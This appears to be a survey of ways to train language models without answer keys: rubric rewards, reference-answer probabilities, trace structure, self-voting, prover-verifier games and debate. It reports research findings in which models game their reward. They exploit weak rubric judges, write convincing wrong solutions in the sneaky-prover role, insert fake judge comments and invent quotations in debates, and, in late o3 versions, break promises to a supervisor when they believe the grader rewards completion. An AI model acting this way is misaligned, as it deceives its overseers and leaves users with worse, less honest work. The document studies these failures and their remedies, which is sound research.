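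An easy way to look for bad translations is to reword a sentence without changing its meaning and translate it again. If the two formal statements are not equivalent, at least one is wrong. The test can't catch a misreading that the model repeats every time. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness* (2025) studies how sensitive models are to this kind of rewording.

This problem is smallest in mathematics, because mathematical terms have exact definitions and experts have already checked many of those definitions in Mathlib. Outside mathematics, the whole dispute may be about how to translate the claim. To formalise Hart's rule against vehicles in the park, someone has to write down whether a toy car is a vehicle. Lean can then prove either that the rule bans toy cars or that it doesn't, depending on what that person wrote.

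## Rubrics as Rewards: training where there is no answer key

Lean and answer keys are little help with most medical questions, because a good reply has to get several things right at once and two doctors may word it differently. DeepSeek used reward models for such general tasks when it trained R1, but a reward model's single score doesn't show which parts of a reply raised or lowered it. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI tried a checklist instead.

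### How a checklist becomes a reward

For each question, a language model writes a rubric, a list of 7 to 20 criteria that a good response should meet. It usually has a reference answer to work from. A label on each criterion sets its weight in training: 1.0 for essential points, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common pitfall. A judge, in this case GPT-4o mini, then marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

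r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k),

where w is a criterion's weight and c is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. If the only criterion is that the final answer matches a key, this is the ordinary outcome reward of RLVR.

In a second variant, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response one score from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, but it is harder to tell why a response got its score.

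### A high score for a dangerous dose

One of the paper's training questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula multiplies his base deficit (a measure of the acidity, here 40) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents. Correcting the acidity that fast could harm him, so the reference answer is about 150.

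The paper's rubric for this question has seven criteria. Suppose it had only four of them and was used to grade two responses. The first works through the formula and recommends all 780 milliequivalents. The second recommends about 150 and adds nothing else.

| Criterion | Weight | Recommends 780, with working | Recommends 150, without working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
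| Recommends about 150 in the first four hours | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Notes that the base deficit means severe acidosis | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
| Reward | | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The dangerous response gets twice the reward of the safe one, and GRPO would make it more probable. Under the instructions for writing rubrics, a response that fails an essential criterion is invalid, but the reward formula only deducts that criterion's weight. Setting the reward to 0 whenever a response fails an essential criterion would be closer to the instructions. It would also give 0 to the short, safe response, which leaves out a formula that the rubric treats as essential.

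Changing the weights can't account for a danger that the rubric doesn't mention. A response that met all four criteria and then recommended injecting the remaining 630 milliequivalents at once would still score 1. A judge giving an overall score might penalize that recommendation, because its score doesn't have to be a sum of the rubric items.

### Results in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. They compared rubrics with a simpler method in which the same judge scored each response from 1 to 10 without criteria. The overall-score rubric variant did best, beating the simpler method by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA Diamond.

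GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench responses, so part of the 31% gain may reflect that judge's biases. The smaller gain on GPQA Diamond is more reliable evidence because those questions have an answer key.

A further experiment used 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing, which helps to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer:

| Training | HealthBench score |
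|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer and a rubric each added about eight percentage points on their own, and together they added twelve. Much of the benefit therefore depends on someone having already written a good answer. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

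Rubrics helped weak judges most. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, the trained model scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. Removing the pitfall criteria, which would have to catch a mistake like the extra 630 milliequivalents, made no difference to the score (37.2% either way). Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it is hard for a model writing a rubric to anticipate which mistakes others will make.

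### The probability of a reference answer

A reference answer can also replace the judge. *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Native Reasoning Training (NRT). The model writes a reasoning trace, and the software then computes the probability the model assigns to each token of the reference answer. A trace earns a reward if it makes the reference answer more probable than an empty trace does.

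How the reward averages token probabilities matters because most words in an answer are easy to predict. Suppose the reference answer to the egg problem is "160 eggs are left", each word is one token, and with no trace the model gives "160" a probability of 0.1 and each of the other words 0.9. A useful trace raises "160" to 0.9, while a useless one leaves it at 0.1 but raises the other three words to 1. If the reward is the plain average of the four probabilities, the useful trace gains 0.2 and the useless one 0.075. One version of NRT weights each token by the negative logarithm of its original probability, so that hard tokens count for more. With weights that add up to 1, the useful trace gains 0.70 and the useless one only 0.01.

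The plain average rewards useful traces even less when a long answer has few hard words, and training with it can collapse into trivial or empty traces. The researchers trained Llama and Mistral models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 200,000 questions with answers but no example traces. NRT did better than both imitating the answers and earlier methods that also relied on the probability of a reference answer.

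This method comes close to rewarding causal importance directly, since a trace has to change the model's prediction to earn anything. It does not require the steps to be valid. The egg trace with two cancelling errors ends in 160 and would probably earn nearly the full reward, as would a trace that gave the number without any reasoning. The method also penalises good answers that differ from the reference. A trace leading to an equally good research plan could make the reference plan less probable and earn nothing.

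### Rewarding the shape of a trace

*SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs no reference answer because it rewards how a reasoning trace is organised. Earlier studies had found that accurate reasoning tends to have a "small-world" structure, in which related kinds of step form tight clusters and any two kinds are only a few moves apart.

To measure this, a separate model turns each step of the trace into a list of numbers representing its meaning. An algorithm groups similar steps, ideally by function, such as planning, calculating or checking. The groups become points in a graph, with a line between two groups whenever a step from one directly follows a step from the other. The reward is

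SR = C/2 + 1/(1 + L).

C measures how often two neighbours of the same group are also neighbours of each other, and L is the average number of moves between groups. If a trace plans, calculates, checks and stops, its graph is a chain of three points with C = 0 and L = 4/3, so the reward is 0.43. If the trace goes back to planning after the check, the chain becomes a triangle, and C, L and the reward are all 1.

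The reward is higher when the model returns to an earlier kind of step, whether or not it has a reason to. Replacing 180 with 170 would probably leave the graph unchanged. A model could also raise its score by adding an unnecessary planning sentence after each check.

Even so, training on this reward raised Qwen3-4B's average on four mathematics tests from 64.5% to 72.2%. GRPO with correct answers reached 71.7%, and two other methods without labels reached 71.1% and 71.5%. Because four such different rewards gave results within about one point of each other, the structure of the trace is unlikely to explain most of the gain. Random rewards had also improved an earlier Qwen model. The result on open-ended requests is stronger evidence for this reward, since SARL improved WildBench scores by an average of 30.4% under GRPO and did better than training on people's preferences between responses.

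### Agreement among the model's own answers

Another way to train without an answer key is to derive one from the model's own answers. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and treated the most common answer as correct. Responses that gave this answer earned a reward of 1, and the rest earned 0.

They trained on the test questions without the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA Diamond. Other researchers found that this model had memorised many MATH problems, so the largest gains should be treated with some caution. Llama 3.1 8B improved less on MATH-500, from 48.6% to 63.7%.

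Voting needs short answers that a program can compare, so it can't be used for essays or medical advice. More fundamentally, it rewards a mistake that most responses share. Suppose a model answers the egg problem 16 times. In 15 responses it forgets the broken eggs and writes 180, and in the other it gets the right answer, 160. Under GRPO, each wrong response has an advantage of +0.26 and the right one has −3.87, so the update makes 180 even more common. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop and reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

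With enough training, a model can also learn to agree with itself without solving anything. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) found that rewards based on voting at first worked about as well as rewards based on correct answers. On the largest set of problems, accuracy on new questions peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model had started to write near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. Giving every question the same answer is an optimal strategy for this reward.

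In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), some of whom had developed TTRL, tested rewards based on the model's own agreement or confidence. They found the same rise and fall with every one. They argue that all of these rewards reinforce the answers the model already tends to give. Training on small sets of questions avoided the collapse, so the method is more suitable for adapting a model to a particular test than for general training.

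Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why wrong votes do so little harm early on. Each update combines the adjustments from a whole batch of questions, and a question's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. If the model forgets the broken eggs in one problem and misreads a triangle in another, the two wrong labels push it in unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while the correct labels push it in a common direction and add up.

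For purely random errors the effect is easy to calculate. If a share ε of the correct labels flip at random, the expected update is

(1 − 2ε) × the update from correct labels.

At ε = 0.3 the update is 40% of its normal size but points the same way. When the researchers instead flipped 30% of the labels using a rule based on response length that applied to every question, the update no longer pointed the right way. Training on correct answers still ended ahead of voting. Wilson and colleagues found that rewards favouring one kind of response on every question, such as those from a learned reward model, did worse than voting in this comparison. Rubrics have this problem too, because a judge may make the same mistake on thousands of questions.

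### Learning to satisfy the judge

Gunjal and other researchers at Scale AI later measured such mistakes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using rubric scores from GPT-4o mini, and had three much stronger models from different companies mark the same responses against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they counted the criteria that GPT-4o mini had newly marked as met but all three stronger models rejected.

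In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training, and in science from 63% to 75%. Some of the rise could be because genuine improvements became rarer, so the judge's ordinary mistakes made up a larger share of the new credits. But the model's HealthBench score also peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the judge's scores kept rising.

The judge's mistakes were fairly simple. It often gave credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion, never stated the required point, or only mentioned the right topic. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the share of rejected credits in medicine didn't rise, staying between 15% and 21%. The same kinds of mistakes remained, in nearly the same proportions.

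Even with a better judge, gpt-oss-120b, training produced a medical model that the three stronger models rated higher on the rubric but lower in overall quality. They preferred its responses to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. When they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the original model's responses on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. The trained model wrote longer responses with more claims, including more false ones.

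The judges without a rubric may have been wrong. The same model's score on HealthBench, whose criteria were written by physicians, kept rising until the end of training. But about three-quarters of HealthBench's weight also rewards including things, so it may not detect the same decline. Gunjal and colleagues' main medical result also relies on HealthBench.

Doctors did not compare the responses, which would have been the best test, so the gap of 39% to 65% is between a weak judge and strong ones. The stronger models' marks had agreed with those of human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, with an F1 of 79 to 81, but these models may share blind spots. In mathematics, where experts did mark the work, even GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had rejected.

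### Later versions of o3 and their grader

The worst outcome would be a model that learns to work out what the grader rewards and do that, whatever its users or developers want. As long as the grader rewards the right things, such a model behaves just like a well-intentioned one. In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported a way to tell the two apart (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

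The researchers took versions of o3 from different points in a training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing an OpenAI grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leadership that values finishing the task. They used training documents instead of a prompt, which would have been simpler, because a capable model might have recognised the prompt as a test. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

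| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed honesty would earn the reward, so a test with a grader that rewarded honesty would have made it look better. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents put two other authorities in conflict, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed little during training.

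These versions came from a run to improve o3's abilities, without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The run didn't test rubrics either, but it is still bad news for rubric training, because a model can learn more about a judge with known habits than about a comparison with the number 160. Højmark and colleagues also found that training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

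### Is judging easier than writing?

The most promising reply is that the judge has the easier job. Someone who can't write a good story can often tell which of two stories is better, and the same may be true of a model. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define the difference as

gap = average quality of the response a model picks from N of its own − average quality of a single response.

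They had Qwen3 models write several stories and choose the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2 measured the quality. The chosen story was better than a single attempt even when the model chose between only two. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one.

This doesn't show that the judge stays reliable when a model is trained against it. Choosing among ordinary stories is easier than spotting the flaws in stories from a model that hundreds of updates have trained to produce what the judge favors. When the researchers trained a model on one criterion, such as plot coherence, its stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then fell.

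Their method, RcRL, therefore keeps changing what it rewards. The judge is a frozen copy of the original model. It compares every pair of responses on one criterion at a time, and a response's score on that criterion is the share of the other responses it beats. For creative writing, RcRL adds a criterion every 100 training steps. The newest gets half the weight and the older ones share the rest. If a response beats six of the seven others on the newest criterion, three on one older criterion and four on another, its reward is ½ × 6/7 + ¼ × 3/7 + ¼ × 4/7, or 0.68. Unlike scores out of 10, these rewards can't all reach the maximum at once.

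Three professional annotators compared 500 pairs of stories each and preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original 70.5% of the time. On the FictionBench writing test, with GPT-5.2 as the judge, the trained model beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons, while a version trained with a fixed rubric beat the original in 57.5%. The model kept improving for more than 1,000 training steps. HealthBench scores improved by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for the fixed rubric and 13.5% for rubrics specific to each question.

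The annotators' preference for the trained model is the best evidence here that a model can improve at open-ended work without an answer key or a stronger judge. But they compared it only with the original model, not with the one trained on a fixed rubric. The 13 medical criteria came from HealthBench's own rubrics, which makes that test less independent. Fiction is also easier to judge than medical advice, because a reader can tell whether a story is gripping without the medical knowledge needed to spot a wrong dose.

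Other remedies change the rubric itself. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at each step, so the list keeps changing during training. In Motwani and colleagues' tests, a version of this raised the win rate on FictionBench from 57.5% to 65.7% but lowered it on another writing test from 61.1% to 55.4%. *RubricArmor* (2026) finds and repairs defects in rubrics before training begins. To make such remedies easier to test, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases so they could see when a model began to exploit them (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*).

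### Which methods look at the reasoning

| Method | What it needs | What earns the reward | What it can reward by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Criteria and a judge | A response that the judge says meets the criteria | Whatever the judge misses or the rubric omits |
| NRT | A reference answer | A trace that makes the reference answer more probable | Invalid steps that lead to it |
| SARL | A trace with several steps | The arrangement of the steps | False steps in a good arrangement |
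| Voting | Short, comparable answers | The most common answer | A shared mistake |

NRT and SARL use the trace but do not check whether anything in it is true, and voting does not use the trace at all. A rubric can come closest to checking reasoning, because a criterion can require the response to show a calculation, as the criterion about 780 milliequivalents does. This applies to the working in the response, which may differ from the model's separate trace. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, mentions work in mathematics that penalises spurious steps that checking only the final answer would miss.

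A developer could also have the judge read the trace, but OpenAI avoided this kind of training with o1. In the o3 experiments, the versions of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in about 30% of their responses to tests of this behaviour. A judge that marked them down for this reasoning might only teach them to stop writing it down, and developers could then no longer see it.

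## Prover-verifier games and debate: making reasoning checkable by a weaker judge

Judges that apply rubrics fail once a model learns what they overlook. This is hardest to prevent when the model knows more than anyone who could check its work and no answer key exists. Researchers have tried two main remedies. They either train the solver to write solutions that a weaker model can check, or have a second strong model argue against the solver in front of a weaker judge.

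### A helpful solver, a sneaky solver and a small verifier

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried the first remedy at OpenAI with school mathematics. Their game uses two models from the GPT-4 family: a prover that writes solutions, and a verifier that scores how likely each solution is to be right. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's initial training compute. The prover is instructed to play either a helpful role, in which it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, or a sneaky role, in which it should write wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

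Each round has two phases:

1. The researchers train a fresh copy of the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They train a fresh copy of the prover against this verifier, in both roles.

If a trick fools the verifier in one round, the verifier is trained on it in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find a new trick.

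The prover's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for the same problem. Suppose the verifier gives three solutions scores of 4, 3 and −1, which average 2:

| Solution | Score minus average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and clear | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong but plausible | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Right but hard to follow | −3 | −1 | −1 |

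Any solution that scores below average gets −1, so being right is not enough for the helpful prover.

### What legibility cost

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover on final answers alone in OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. They report that human contractors, given 45 seconds to judge each solution, made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

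After the prover-verifier game, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as they had judged the original model's. But the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as one trained only on answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for the one trained only on answers.

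The verifier also became harder to fool. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In round 1, the sneaky prover writes that 5 × 9 is 36. By round 3 its arithmetic is correct, but it makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya, so the father comes out at 75 instead of 45. To notice the error, a reader has to compare the solution with the question. Human checkers also seemed to find the later sneaky solutions harder to judge, but this was a pilot study in which they saw the rounds in order and may have become tired or more practised.

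The verifier had to be weaker than the prover, but not too weak. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable, and one solution to the problem about Shawna's father included rambling text about "useful concepts" before its answer of 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high, but the solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it.

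This experiment only simulates the hard case, because both the verifier's labels and the prover's rewards came from known answers. A solution also counted as right if its final answer was right, so the verifier would have learned to accept the egg trace with its two cancelling errors. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to problems without them, but they did not test this. Yu and colleagues' measure of sufficiency also uses the idea of a weaker reader, but it needs no answer key.

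Part of the legibility tax may arise because the prover had no separate reasoning trace, so it had to work out the answer and convince the verifier in the same text. Kim and Lee separated these tasks by first training a solver for accuracy, then training a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a small verifier could check.

With Llama 2 models of 7 billion parameters, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translator's versions got 56.9%. The researchers' own version of the original game got 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. Training the translator also used the answer key, because the translator lost reward for making a wrong solution convincing.

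### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Debate leaves more of the checking to the models. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models to argue before a human judge in a zero-sum game. The models state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then the judge picks a winner. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

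One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are only six. The judge makes her split her count in two, and her opponent, Bob, picks the half he thinks is wrong:

| Alice's disputed claim | Her counts for the two halves | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 1 to 16 | 4 from 1 to 8, 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 3 primes from 9 to 16 | 1 from 9 to 12, 2 from 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
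| 2 primes from 13 to 16 | 1 from 13 to 14, 1 from 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
| 1 prime from 15 to 16 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and that 15 is 3 × 5. If Alice's total is false, she can't make the halves add up to it without giving a false count for at least one of them. A dispute over the first billion numbers would take about 30 such splits.

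The same narrowing can work in ordinary language. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a model defends a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value, and the dispute narrows to a single library call, then to which version of the library is installed. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

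### How far a weak judge could reach

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to estimate what debate could achieve in principle. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. H alone can solve the problems in the class P. If a model proposes a solution and H checks it, together they can solve the problems in NP, whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time.

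A critic extends this further. If q is the question and y is Bob's reply, Alice can win when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each additional turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns.

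The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never misjudges a simple step. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve all of PSPACE. Their only experiment was a small one in which two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that could see nothing else. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

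### When the honest debater can't find the flaw

Bob can challenge the flawed half of an argument only if he can tell which half is flawed. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, tested debate with human debaters and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Suppose Alice gives a 1,000-step argument for a conclusion that Bob knows is false. If he can't find the bad step, a random challenge has only a one in 1,000 chance of hitting it. The judge can't take his word that there is an error, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a valid argument. Barnes and Christiano had no solution to this obfuscated arguments problem.

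Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. But the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form that a person could judge. For a large program, this would mean explaining in advance why every part of the code works.

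The 2025 protocol keeps the narrowing but has Bob estimate probabilities instead of finding errors. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims, and Bob gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks one whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither can locate the flaw in Alice's argument, she can't show that Bob's probabilities are wrong, so Bob wins without having to find it.

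This rule can also defeat valid arguments. If all 100 steps of an argument must be right and Bob gives each a 99% chance, the whole argument has a 37% chance of being right, assuming independent errors. The protocol's guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a stable argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the steps have little effect on the conclusion. A program with many overlapping tests is more likely to meet this condition than a long proof in which every line matters. Without stability, an honest Bob can still defeat false arguments on average, but some true ones will also lose. An early version of the main theorem contained an error, which later members of the team fixed by changing the definition of stability.

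Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models to play this game on questions about long reading passages. The prover and estimator did not become more truthful, and instead exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between what the game rewards at equilibrium and what training can find. That may be right, but both models had only 1 billion parameters, which is probably too small to show whether stronger models would fail the same way.

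### Debates that help judges without training

Debate has helped most clearly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which debaters helped judges answer questions about a story that only the debaters could read. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training the debaters could help too. The gains were less reliable when the judge had the same information as the debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that weaker models judging stronger ones did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone.

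Carro and colleagues' own experiments used unfamiliar scientific topics, such as mirror life. Each participant chose which of two statements was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model instead argued for one statement, which could be false, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement is encouraging, but the final accuracy of 57.6% is still low. A coin toss would get 50%, and if the percentages come from 92 people, as they appear to, the difference could be due to chance. Groups of people did better, with weighted voting raising their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

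Model judges started with much higher accuracy and gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, may explain some of this variation. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2 and defended its answer. In the debates, a critic, which was another copy of that model, also said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was right. The last column below shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, compared with hearing only the solver:

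| Task | Strong model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120b (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20b (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
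| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The two smallest gains could be chance. A large gap in problem-solving ability was not enough, as the third row shows. The critic had to be better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge had to check the critic's objections rather than just summarise them. These two conditions are more a plausible hypothesis than a rule, because they rest on only five pairings. In the three successful pairings, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points, while its rate of rejecting right ones changed little. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

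### Training a solver against a critic

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) warns that a model in training can easily exploit an untrained judge, even on school mathematics. The exploits there were ordinary wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic prevents this. At Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on AIME-style problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The same model played both Alice, who wrote solutions, and Bob, who criticised them. The judge ruled eight times on each solution. If six rulings favoured Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure results and to train one model for comparison.

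| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap to training with an answer key. More importantly, it kept accuracy near its peak, whereas without a critic accuracy later fell as the reward kept rising. A developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training to avoid that fall. Without a critic, Alice had learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob, which appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training. Asking her to set out numbered steps didn't help. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, so steps that look easy to check are not necessarily a safeguard.

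Letting Alice reply to the critique helped further when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals, but their models had not trained against the judge.

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing long critiques, so the researchers capped them at between 50 and 150 words. With the weakened judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solutions and falsely accused her of misreading the question. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by another group in which accuracy rose even as the critic increasingly misled the judge.

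This debate also doesn't directly reward valid reasoning, because the judge rules only on whether Alice's final answer is right. If Alice submitted the egg trace, Bob could correctly object that 15 × 12 is 180, but the judge should still rule for her because 160 is the right answer. To reward sound steps, the judge would have to rule on the argument as well.

Researchers hope debate can do more than improve accuracy. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues (2025) consider using it to train AI research agents not to sabotage their work, for example by inventing results. Their argument requires that an agent learns to debate well, that this makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. The second requirement may fail, since Kenton and colleagues' Bob became better at winning without becoming honest. They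 have yet to test debate training on tasks such as open-ended research, where a judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one.
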